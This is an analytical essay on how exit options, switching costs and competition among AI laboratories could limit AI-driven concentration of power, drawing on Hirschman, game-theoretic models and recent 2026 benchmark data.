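# Exit options as a safeguard against AI-driven concentration of power

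## Exit, voice and the worry that AI will concentrate power

An exit option is a usable alternative a person, firm or country could turn to after leaving a more powerful party. A tenant with another flat to move into has one, and so does a shop with a second wholesaler. The landlord or wholesaler has less room to raise the price or make threats because the tenant or shop can leave. Economists use the term *outside option* for the best arrangement someone would have after leaving.

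A few companies make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a few governments have authority over those companies. If one company, or the state that controls it, pulled far ahead of everyone else, people who relied on its systems might have no alternative to switch to. The terms "exit" and "voice", which are useful for thinking about this problem, come from the economist Albert Hirschman (1915–2012).

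### Hirschman and the Nigerian railways

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about what people do when a firm, organisation or state they deal with gets worse. They can *exit*, by leaving it or no longer using what it provides, or they can stay and use *voice*, which covers complaint, protest, bargaining and voting. Susan Helper, applying the scheme to manufacturers and their suppliers, quotes Hirschman's definition of voice as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from" a bad state of affairs. *Loyalty* is an attachment that makes people stay, and perhaps speak up, when they could leave. Hirschman later complained, in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, that economists had overlooked what voice can do because they admired competition so much.

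The idea came out of fieldwork. Hirschman toured a set of World Bank projects in the mid-1960s, and *Development Projects Observed* lists among them the modernisation of the Nigerian Railway Corporation and its 300-mile extension into Bornu. The railway was losing traffic to lorries. It was losing even the groundnut trade, although trains should have the advantage in carrying a bulky cargo some 800 miles to the ports. The railway's managers did not improve, even though standard economics predicts that losing customers will frighten managers into doing better.

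Hirschman explained that the managers could tolerate the lost revenue because the public treasury would cover it. Meanwhile, the shippers who cared most about bad service, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch to lorries, which removed the pressure for reform. Exit worked well enough for the shippers who left, but it didn't help those who still needed the trains and may have left them worse off.

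So the ability to leave can help in two ways, which later scholars have modeled formally. It lets people escape a powerful party, and it may also restrain how that party treats those who remain. The Nigerian shippers escaped, but their ability to leave didn't protect those who remained.

### What concentration of power means

Concentration of power, in the broad sense, is a shift that lets a few people or organisations impose their will on many with few effective checks. It comes in degrees, and Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme case in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They follow the sociologist Max Weber in treating power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. Their extreme case has three components. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire great economic, political or military power, or great power over what people know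 and believe. Second, the actor or group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes entrenched, in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

Exit bears most directly on entrenchment. One route to entrenchment that Stead and Hobbs describe is technological dependency, in which a society comes to need AI systems because it can no longer function without them or because the alternatives have disappeared. That leaves people with nowhere else to go. Another route is human redundancy. People have kept a stake in states and firms partly because rulers and employers needed them as workers, customers and soldiers. Automation could remove each of those needs, and rulers and employers would then have little reason to mind if people left.

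Plenty of harm falls below this high bar. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, places the problem much earlier, at the point where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review. On this view, people need a practical way to contest what a provider does, and the theoretical existence of a rival product is not enough. Exit is relevant at both levels but helps more at the lower one, since a firm can respond to a bad contract by changing supplier but cannot protect itself from an automated army that way.

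Leaving also means something different depending on who holds the power. If the holder is a laboratory, meaning a company that develops *frontier models* (the most capable AI models at a given time), customers who dislike it can in principle switch to another. Dario Amodei, who runs the laboratory Anthropic, told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the ongoing concentration of power, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

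A government that controls laboratories, through ownership, law or contracts, is harder to leave than a laboratory alone, because it has courts, police and an army as well as the models. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he fears most: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies. He puts companies last mainly because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. This ranking suits him as the head of an AI company, as he partly concedes, but the point about infrastructure is sound. A customer who switches between two laboratories under the same government is still within that government's reach.

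Power may also become concentrated in a few people inside a company or a government. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that large undertakings have so far needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Leaders had to persuade those people that the work was at least acceptable. If AI systems did the work instead, a handful of executives or officials might need almost nobody's agreement. Amodei similarly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button". The exit of staff, soldiers and officials is what counts against such a group, and customers may play little part.

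In practice these holders could be hard to tell apart. 80,000 Hours illustrates the problem with an invented company, Apex AI, that takes the lead in AI research. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives, and Apex supplies the AI systems that advise the council. A few years later, the company's executives could take over the council outright, but they don't need to. The same profile also says that nothing like this may happen, because the leading developer might not pull far ahead, others might catch up, and commercial competition might keep capable models widely available.

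### How AI reaches the people who use it

Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, divide the AI supply chain into five layers. The first is hardware, mainly graphics processing units, which are chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once. The second is cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which fill data centres with these chips and rent them out. Chips and data centres together are called *compute*. The third layer is training data, meaning text, images, audio and video. Developers use data and compute to train the fourth layer, foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. The fifth is applications such as ChatGPT, which use these models to serve particular users.

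Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, follows the chain further back. Chips need memory, packaging and machines that print circuits, and all of it needs electricity and refined minerals. To compare the layers Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of concentration that Hirschman, the same economist, introduced in 1945. The calculation squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds up the results:

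HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist scores 100², or 10,000, while four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Layer, as measured by Akimitsu | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
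| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production, by country | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge lithography (printing circuits) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

The models, which get most of the public attention, are the least concentrated layer. This is only partly reassuring, because the index measures how users currently divide their business among providers. It does not measure how hard it would be for a customer to switch, or whether the second-best model would do if the best one became unavailable. The modest score for cloud platforms also does not mean that computing power for AI is widely spread. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute capacity.

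Most users do not have their own copy of the model they use. Their application sends requests through an *API*, an interface between programs, to a model running in a data centre. The company that runs the model can alter it, charge more for it, refuse a customer or retire it. By contrast, the developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does with an input, so others can download them and run the model on their own or rented machines. The developer cannot take those copies back, but the people who run them still need chips.

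Exit is harder than it looks because AI applications depend on models, and models depend on data centres. Two rival chatbots may send their requests to the same model, and two rival models may run in the same company's data centres. A customer who switches applications may therefore still depend on the laboratory that caused the problem. A *model router*, a service that gives access to many models through a single interface, makes it easier to switch models but creates a new dependence on the router.

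Economists use *switching cost* for the money, time, data and performance that a customer loses by moving from one provider to another. Cloud companies' fees for taking data out are one example. Gambacorta and Shreeti give a less obvious one, CUDA, the software that Nvidia bundles with its chips. Programmers have built so much on it that a rival chipmaker has to overcome their habits and existing code as well as match Nvidia's hardware. *Lock-in* occurs when switching costs keep customers with a provider they would otherwise leave. (Writers on AI risk also use "lock-in" for something much larger, power that nobody can dislodge.) *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies an old finding about such markets to foundation models: firms invest in winning customers, then profit from them once leaving has become difficult.

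Three arrangements also make it easier to switch providers. *Multi-homing* means using two or more competing providers at the same time, so a customer who drops one already has another. *Interoperability* means that different firms' systems can work together through shared or open interfaces. *Data portability* means that customers can take their data from one service and use it in another.

### Who might need to leave

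For users and businesses, exit means cancelling a subscription, sending requests to a different model, running an open-weight one, or giving up AI altogether. Giving up AI may become the hardest of these. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that people will need AI systems to take part in society, and that a handful of corporations will keep those systems behind APIs. Customers who object to a dominant laboratory's terms but cannot find another model that does the work, or cannot move to it without ruinous cost, are left with voice. Researchers have already used Hirschman's framework to study users' protests over the retirement of a chatbot model.

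Countries face a version of a problem that Hirschman studied long before the railways. Akimitsu recounts his 1945 argument that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit the dependence it has created. A government whose hospitals, ministries and armed forces run on foreign models is in the smaller partner's position, and since the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models the danger is no longer hypothetical. Price is a poor guide to such a country's exposure. Akimitsu observes that an input near the start of the supply chain is usually a small share of the final product's cost, so a rise in its price has little effect, while losing it can stop production. A country's exposure depends instead on whether it could obtain AI elsewhere, or make its own, if a foreign company or government stopped supply.

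Workers, by contrast, provide something, so their exit is to quit or strike. This gives them leverage when the employer needs their work and cannot easily get it elsewhere. States depend on people in a similar way. Amodei notes that autocracies have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to what people will do. AI could leave workers free to quit or strike while ensuring that the employer is not harmed when they do. It could also reduce the number of other jobs available to them.

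### What exit depends on

Across all three groups, exit protects people only under certain conditions.

1. There has to be an alternative that is good enough. It need not equal what the person, firm or country is leaving, but it has to do the job to a standard they can live with.
2. The move has to be affordable, counting the disruption and the lost data as well as the money.
3. The leaver needs permission to go. A contract, an export control or a closed border can block a move that would otherwise be cheap and sensible, and a new supplier must be free to serve the newcomer.
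4. The powerful party has to mind the loss, because it needs the revenue, the labour or the cooperation that would leave.

Strength in one of these conditions does not make up for the lack of another. Free and instant switching does little good if every other model is useless for the task, and an excellent rival model does not help a country that is not allowed to buy it. The Nigerian shippers could leave the railway because lorries were good enough, affordable and open to them, but the railway's management did not mind losing their business. A dominant laboratory with plenty of other income could be just as indifferent to losing customers, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would have even less reason to care who left.

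## How the ability to leave limits what a powerful party can do

The protection an alternative gives can be calculated. Suppose a firm runs its customer service on the dominant AI system. The system is worth q₁ a month to the firm after it pays the bill, and the best alternative is worth q₂. Switching costs a one-off sum S, which the firm spreads over T months when deciding whether to switch.

Now the provider worsens its terms by d a month. It might raise the price, let the quality slip or add a condition that the firm dislikes. The firm gets q₁ − d a month if it stays and q₂ − S/T if it leaves, so it will stay until d passes this limit:

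d = (q₁ − q₂) + S/T

The difference q₁ − q₂ is the provider's lead over its best rival, and S/T is the monthly cost of moving. If q₁ is 100, q₂ is 80, S is 120 and T is 12, the limit on what the provider can take is 20 + 10, or 30 a month. If there is no rival, the firm's only alternative is to do without AI, which is valued at zero here, and the provider can take up to 100. In this example, even a rival that is clearly worse and hard to switch to lowers the limit by 70 per cent.

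A customer loses the same sum if the provider cuts it off. The firm drops from 100 a month to 70 (80 − 10), a loss of 30. It would rather accept any demand that costs it less than 30 a month than lose access, even a demand unrelated to price. In practice, a sudden cut-off probably costs more than a planned move, because the firm has to rebuild its systems in a hurry and may have nothing running in the meantime.

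| Case | q₁ | q₂ | S | T | Limit per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 80 | 120 | 12 | 30 |
| Moving is free | 100 | 80 | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Firm plans only three months ahead | 100 | 80 | 120 | 3 | 60 |
| Leader's system doubles in value | 200 | 80 | 120 | 12 | 130 |
| No alternative | 100 | none | none | none | 100 |

The planning period matters for AI because models improve so quickly. A firm that expects to change systems again in three months has only that long to recover the cost of moving, so the limit doubles to 60. The provider also gains leverage when its own system improves and its rival's does not. If q₁ rises to 200 under the original planning period, the limit rises to 130. A provider that took all 130 would leave the firm with 70, which is what the firm could get by leaving, so its worst case is the same as before. The firm can count on q₂ − S/T regardless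 of the dominant system's quality.

The limit cannot exceed q₁ as long as the firm can go back to working without AI. If moving cost 1,200, the formula would give a limit of 120, but the firm would stop using AI once it had lost 100. A firm that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work cannot go back so easily, so it might accept terms that leave it worse off than before it bought the system.

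When a provider offers the same terms to many customers, as most do, those who can leave protect those who can't. Suppose a provider has a million customers, earns 30 a month from each and raises everyone's price by 10. It now earns 40 from each customer who stays, so the increase is profitable only if fewer than a quarter leave. If a quarter or more would leave, the provider has reason to keep the price down for everyone, including customers who would have paid far more.

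That protection disappears if the provider can set terms for each customer separately. *Exit Left* (Taylor, 2017) examines the equivalent case in labour markets, a town with one employer. An employer who knew the lowest wage each worker would accept could pay each worker exactly that. Real employers don't know this much, so they sort workers by visible traits such as race, sex or age, and pay less to the groups least likely to leave.

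### The exit, voice and loyalty game

The formula shows how far a provider can go before a customer leaves, but not whether the provider would back down to keep the customer. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) study that question in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, using a game between a government and a citizen. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory and its customers.

Two of Hirschman's terms have different meanings in the game. "Loyalty" means putting up with a loss in silence, and does not imply attachment. "Exit" means any change of behaviour that denies the government support, such as emigrating, working less or voting for the opposition.

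Before the game starts, the government has taken a benefit worth 1 from the citizen. The citizen moves first and can exit, protest or stay silent. If the citizen protests, the government either returns the benefit or ignores the protest. If the government ignores the protest, the citizen then chooses whether to exit or stay.

Three quantities determine what happens. E is the value to the citizen of leaving, where staying and accepting the loss counts as 0. L is what the government gains from keeping the citizen, such as taxes, investment or political support. The burden of protest on the citizen is c, which may be an afternoon's effort or a prison sentence.

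| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Citizen stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| Citizen protests, government gives the benefit back | 1 − c | L |
| Citizen protests, government ignores it, citizen leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Citizen protests, government ignores it, citizen stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. A citizen whom the government has ignored will leave only if E is above 0. The government knows this, so if E is 0 or less, it ignores the protest and keeps both the benefit and the citizen. If E is above 0, the government has to choose between giving way, which leaves it with L, and losing the citizen, which leaves it with 1. It gives way only if L is greater than 1.

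The citizen can also work out whether the government would give way, and protest makes sense only if it would. Even then, a citizen with a very good alternative will prefer to leave if E is greater than 1 − c. Clark and colleagues use this to explain why rich people under repressive governments often emigrate when they might have forced a concession by staying to protest.

In the game, if the AI provider takes 40 a month, the firm gets 60 by staying and 70 by leaving. The firm's formula divides the gain from leaving by what the provider took, so E is 10/40, or 0.25. If the provider takes only 20, the firm gets 80 by staying and 70 by leaving, so E is −10/20, or −0.5. The threat to leave is credible exactly when the provider takes more than the limit of 30.

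Now suppose that complaining lowers the firm's payoff by 0.1, and that L is 3, so the provider values the firm's custom at 3 and what it took at 1. When E is 0.25, the provider gives in to a complaint because 3 is more than 1, so the firm does best by complaining. When E is −0.5, the provider ignores any complaint, so the firm does best by not complaining.

This version treats the benefit as a lump that the government keeps even if the citizen goes. A provider that raises a monthly fee keeps only what it collects before the customer leaves. Clark and colleagues cover that situation in a second version, in which a government raises a tax from a low rate, τL, to a high one, τH. A citizen who can move assets elsewhere pays the high rate once and nothing afterwards. The government restores the low rate for such a citizen if

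δ ≥ 1 − τL/τH

where δ is the value it now places on one unit of revenue due in the next period. For rates of 10 and 30 per cent, δ has to be at least two-thirds. A patient government gives way, while one that is desperate for money, or does not expect to be around to collect later, takes what it can now.

A government has little reason to take a benefit that it will have to give back, so Clark and colleagues add an opening move in which it decides whether to take the benefit at all. A government that depends on the citizen (L above 1) takes the benefit unless the citizen could credibly leave, while one that does not depend on the citizen takes it in either case.

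The ability to leave can restrain a powerful party even when no one leaves or complains. One example is the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s, and whose motto translates as "To be, not to be seen". Because exit can work unseen, its effects are hard to study. If few customers leave an AI laboratory and few complain, the laboratory may be treating them well because they could leave, or badly because they can't.

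Clark and colleagues conclude that East Germany's communist government had always depended on its citizens and could ignore them only because they had been unable to leave. The citizens' silence misled most observers in the 1980s, who thought the government was stable and needed little public support. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out for the first time since 1961. Crowds were soon protesting in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government eventually opened the Berlin Wall.

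People with no alternative can still do well in the game if the government doesn't know they have none. A government that thinks a protester might leave may give way to be safe, so Clark and colleagues advise people not to reveal that they lack a credible threat. Customers of an AI company could find this difficult, because the company can see how much they use its system and often what for.

### When the powerful party no longer needs those who leave

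Suppose that E stays at 0.25 but L falls from 3 to 0.5. The provider now gets 0.5 if it gives way and 1 if it ignores the complaint and loses the firm, so it ignores the complaint. A better alternative would not help the firm, because once E is above 0 the provider's decision depends only on whether L is greater than 1. Even if the firm could switch to an excellent rival with no moving costs, the provider would not change its terms to keep the firm.

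Exit then does not restrain the provider, just as it did not restrain the Nigerian railway. The firm that leaves still gets E, but the provider has no reason to treat its other customers any better.

Oil states are the best-known example among political scientists. A government that can live on oil revenue has less need of taxpayers, so it has less reason to worry that they will move their money or stop investing it. Clark and colleagues use the game to explain why natural resource revenue tends to go with authoritarian rule. On their account, the effect should depend on the share of a government's revenue that comes from resources, so a large oil industry need not free a government from its taxpayers if they still provide most of its money. AI that replaced human labour could lower L in a similar way, for employers as well as for governments.

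Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States have all had large resource revenues and remained democracies. Clark and colleagues attribute this to timing, since the money arrived after democratic institutions were firmly established. They also explain why rulers who depend on people might accept such institutions. People who expect a government to need them less in future have no reason to trust its promises, and they may take their money elsewhere now. A parliament that can bind later governments makes the promises more believable. If the same reasoning holds for AI, people will get the most from their ability to leave if they use it while powerful parties still need them, to obtain rights that will outlast that need.

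### The lazy monopoly

Easy exit can also weaken the people who stay. This may have happened on the Nigerian railway, where the customers most likely to complain left first. Taylor (2016), in the draft of *Exit Left*, quotes Hirschman's view that these customers would have been the "most active, reliable, and creative agents of voice".

Hirschman's main example, apart from railways, was schools. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. The state school loses little of its income, but it loses the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it. Private schools have to cover their costs, so the threat of losing pupils gives them a reason to maintain quality. The gap between the two kinds of school widens, and poorer children remain in the worse schools.

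*Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020), a study of online communities, cites Hirschman's idea of the "lazy monopolist", who would rather have a quiet life than keep every customer it could overcharge. Such a firm benefits from a little competition, which draws off the "most fastidious and well-to-do customers". If 5 per cent of customers make nearly all the complaints, losing them costs the firm perhaps 5 per cent of its revenue but removes nearly all the pressure to improve. A dominant AI laboratory could likewise welcome the departure of expert users who take their test results and public criticism to a rival.

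Online platforms may lose even less when someone leaves. Frey and Schneider point out that advertisers, rather than users, often pay for a platform. When a user quits one of its discussion groups in disgust, the company may even benefit, because it learns a little more about that user's tastes and can sell advertising accordingly. The company gains this way only if the user stays on the platform, so the argument applies to moves that look like exit but keep the user with the same company.

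Hirschman also made the opposite argument, that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. Taylor thinks readers have neglected this argument, and combines the two to predict what happens to the people with the fewest resources as leaving gets easier. At first they become less secure, because better-off people leave and stop complaining on everyone's behalf. If leaving gets easier still, the poorest can also go, or credibly threaten to, and may end up safer than when nobody could leave. Taylor therefore advises making exit much easier, especially for those who now find it hardest.

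In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa also expects the worst results in the middle, where leaving is possible but difficult and people may be slow both to leave and to organise. Schoppa is far less confident about getting past that middle range. In Schoppa's view, powerful parties respond to discontent when leaving is very easy, and again when nobody can leave and people have to organise instead. Schoppa borrows the example of a dictator considering a fivefold rise in the price of water. Nobody can do without water or easily find it elsewhere, so a sudden rise could bring out a few protesters and then a great many.

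This contradicts Clark and colleagues, who hold that protest is ineffective unless the protesters could leave. Part of the dispute is about definitions. They count voting against a government as exit, whereas Hirschman counts it as voice, so some of the power they credit to exit comes from voting. The dispute is also about substance. Their basic game assumes that the government already knows everything that matters and that one side can gain only at the other's expense. But Schoppa thinks rulers often don't know how much harm a policy does and have some interest in finding out. Even a ruler who only wants taxes does not want farmers to eat their seed corn. Protest provides information about the harm, and the ruler may change course long before there is any danger of a revolt.

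Even when nobody can leave, complaints seem able to help if the ruler and the people share an interest or the ruler is badly informed. Schoppa accepts that otherwise protesters need some way to withhold support. A government or laboratory that used AI to track discontent directly would learn less from complaints, which would weaken Schoppa's argument in the cases where a dominant party has the best AI.

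Nobody has measured where the dangerous middle begins. Schoppa's curves illustrate an argument, and Schoppa ends the article by calling for experiments and observational studies. The argument is still a reason for caution about markets with a few similar AI providers. Hirschman analyzes a case in which three carmakers all sell unsafe cars, and customers can switch among them for years without getting any of them to build a safer one. Customers of three AI laboratories with the same bad terms would face the same problem.

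### Exit as protection against domination

The economic argument is about what a powerful party takes. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, object to the power to interfere, even when it isn't used. Philip Pettit says that one person dominates another by having "the capacity to interfere with impunity and at will" in the other's choices. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

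On this view, the 30 a month in the worked example matters even if the provider never takes it, because it is the most the provider could take without losing the firm. A provider that charges a fair price out of goodwill has just as much power as one that doesn't. Taylor similarly argues that the only employer in a town might pay more than it had to, but that the extra money would be charity that the workers had no way to insist on. Anaconda Copper came close to being the only employer in Butte, Montana, for much of its history.

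Pettit calls power arbitrary when it does not follow the interests and ideas of the people subject to it, so not every restriction is domination. He imagines someone who gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If the drinker later demands the key without notice and the friend refuses, the friend is doing what the drinker originally asked.

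Republican theorists have usually tried to make power follow people's interests by giving them a say through votes, courts and protest. Taylor argues that the ability to leave can often work as well or better. People who can choose among many employers or suppliers do not have to explain what they want, and those who do complain are more likely to be heard. For this to work, exit must be "legally enabled, economically feasible, and costly to potential abusers". These requirements correspond to three of the conditions for exit in the previous section. Competition is meant to supply the fourth, a good enough alternative.

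Pettit accepts much of this for labour markets. In a market that works well, workers can leave an employer who treats them badly and move to another. Pettit thinks the best protection would be an unconditional basic income from the state, because workers could then leave a bad job without having found a better one. Taylor adds strict competition law and grants to help workers move to places with more jobs.

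*Voting with Your Feet* (Warren, 2011) makes a similar argument about democracy. Warren thinks democratic theorists have concentrated on votes and debate and left exit to economists. People who lack the time, education or organisation to make themselves heard usually stay silent, and a right to leave may give them power that a right to speak does not. Warren would build such rights into public services, for instance by giving parents vouchers to spend at a school of their choice.

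This case is much harder to make for leaving a country. Pettit rejects the idea that emigration can protect people from domination by their state. Taylor is more hopeful, mainly about towns and provinces, because people can move between them at moderate cost and take their taxes with them. But Taylor admits that few besides large companies and a global elite can easily escape an abusive national government. In *Commercial Republicanism*, Taylor (2024) distinguishes domination by states from domination by other citizens, and commercial republicans hope that well-designed markets will reduce both. The distinction matters if a state takes control of a dominant AI laboratory, since states are harder to leave than companies.

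Critics of all these proposals object that exit favours people who can afford to move. Clark and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this, although they were trying to explain something else. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments looked after industries that used advanced technology, whose skilled people could leave, and preyed on the rest of the population. They also think the American government rescued banks faster than carmakers in 2008 partly because financial firms could move more easily.

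Customers of an AI provider may differ just as much. Two customers might both get value worth 100 a month from the dominant system and 80 from its rival. If one is a software company whose own engineers can make the switch for 24, or 2 a month over a year, the provider can take at most 22 a month from it. If the other is a medical practice that would have to pay consultants 600, or 50 a month, it can lose up to 70 a month. The software company's threat to leave also protects the practice if the provider has to offer both the same terms, but not if it can bargain with each separately.

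Taylor proposes paying to help people leave when they would find it hardest, for example with school vouchers that are worth more to poor families than to rich ones. Schoppa doubts that this would discipline providers. No hospital depends much on one patient, and most families have only a few hospitals or schools within reach, so choice would often leave people in the dangerous middle. The American research on charter schools that Taylor cites found that poor pupils who attended them made faster progress than similar pupils in ordinary state schools. This is good evidence that leaving helps those who leave, but it does not show that the schools they left improved.

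The political philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh raises a related objection about work. Looking for a new job takes time and money, and workers who quit risk unemployment and poverty, so many will put up with bad treatment. Hsieh therefore wants workers to have a right to contest decisions inside the firm. Taylor worries that the officials and unions enforcing such rights could become domineering themselves, and would grant these rights only where competition is impossible or very hard to create.

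If one AI laboratory dominated a market and had no usable rival, its customers could need a vote, a board seat or some other formal power that produces a binding decision. Frey and Schneider call this *effective voice* and distinguish it from *affective voice*, the chance to express a view and hope that someone in charge will act on it. Most online platforms offer only affective voice.

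## Whether one laboratory's lead would leave usable alternatives

An alternative to the dominant AI system only has to be good enough for the job, but for some jobs that standard keeps rising. A company that uses AI to sort invoices needs a fixed level of accuracy. Once a rival model reaches that level, the leader can pull further ahead without making the company any more dependent. A bank that uses AI to trade against other banks needs a model about as good as theirs, so its standard rises whenever the leader improves. A hospital defending its network against hackers who have the best model also needs to keep up. If one laboratory pulled ahead, the bank and the hospital would run out of alternatives long before the company sorting invoices.

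### What widens a lead and what narrows it

The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people use it. If two laboratories each spend $1 billion on training, the one with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, and the one with 20 million has to recover $50. The larger laboratory can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on compute for its next model. It may also pay less for that compute. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission found an internal document in which a cloud company employee complained that a few large customers were getting scarce chips at steep discounts and hoarding them.

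Customers also supply data that shows a laboratory where its model fails, such as corrections and records of which tasks the system finished or abandoned. It is unclear how much this data helps, and the FTC's staff left its effect on competing developers for later study. A better model can also help its developers write code and run experiments, so the next model arrives sooner.

Other forces help the followers. Researchers publish some of their ideas and take others with them when they change jobs. A follower can skip the leader's dead ends and train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called *distillation*. Open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

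Costs are also falling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. The leader benefits from cheaper chips and better algorithms too, so falling costs do not close the gap by themselves. But they bring any fixed standard of performance within reach of more developers, which helps the company with the invoices much more than it helps the bank.

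### Whether automated research could make a lead decisive

Stead and Hobbs distinguish a lead that one laboratory builds gradually from one that opens rapidly through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. The worry is that a laboratory only a few months ahead could start such an explosion first, and that its rivals could then never catch up.

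Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a rival three months behind the leader is 3.5 points behind. If the leader's models then became good enough to triple the speed of its research, the rival would reach the same level three months later, but the leader would by then be 10.5 points ahead. That is somewhat more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

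But the rival's research then speeds up as well. If both continue at triple speed, the gap stays at 10.5 points and the rival reaches any fixed standard three months after the leader, the same lag as at the start.

A three-month lead would need a very large speed-up to be decisive on its own. At thirty times the normal pace, the leader would gain 105 points in that time, about twice the total rise since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. Alternatively, the leader could use the three months to stop its rival from catching up, by buying the chips the rival needs, hiring its best researchers or persuading a government to restrict it.

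The argument depends on four premises. AI has to take over nearly all of the research, including the parts that now rest on human judgement. Each advance has to bring the next one sooner. The leader has to keep its methods to itself, and it has to get far enough ahead before anyone else automates research in the same way.

Compute may limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes time on chips however quickly the ideas come. If those experiments take up half of research time, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. Tripling it would require cutting research time by two-thirds, and a thirtyfold speed-up would require cutting it by 97 per cent. People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that AI systems doing the research would choose better experiments, run smaller ones and find ways to train good models on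 fewer chips. Much of the disagreement is about how much these changes could help, which nobody has been able to test at the relevant scale.

Ideas may also get harder to find. If each advance takes twice as much research as the last but makes research only one and a half times faster, progress slows even if AI does all the work.

A laboratory that sells its best model lets rivals study it and train on its answers. Keeping the model secret avoids this, but the laboratory then gives up revenue it could have spent on chips.

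Some of the feedback has probably begun, since *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts AI building AI first among the year's themes. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, when Epoch's earlier trend pointed to about 168. The model was about five months ahead of that trend, at the upper edge of Epoch's predicted range. This is weak evidence that progress is accelerating, and weaker evidence that one laboratory is pulling away from the others, because OpenAI had released a close competitor by 17 November.

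### How close the leading laboratories are now

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table compares the top model with the best one from any other laboratory at five points in 2026. The January scores come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in*, and the latest from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm has made the index harder several times, so scores in different rows are not always comparable.

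| 2026 | Leader | Best rival | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 50 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), 49 | 1 | The Decoder |
| July | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 | Artificial Analysis |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 53 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 53 | 0 | Artificial Analysis |
| Late October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 57 | 1 | Artificial Analysis |
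| Mid-November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 62 | 3 | Artificial Analysis |

Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by eight points, and GPT-6.2 Astra then cut the lead to three. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 60.

Ordinary users may hardly notice such differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the formula for chess ratings, a 22-point lead means voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 times in 100. These votes probably understate the differences on long or specialised tasks, where few voters can tell which answer is right.

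The lead on Epoch's index changed hands seven times in about twenty months from the start of 2025, when OpenAI held it. Google took the lead in March, OpenAI in April, Google in November, OpenAI in December and Anthropic in June 2026. OpenAI then regained it with GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Anthropic retook the lead with Fable 5.2. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts twelve changes since March 2023.

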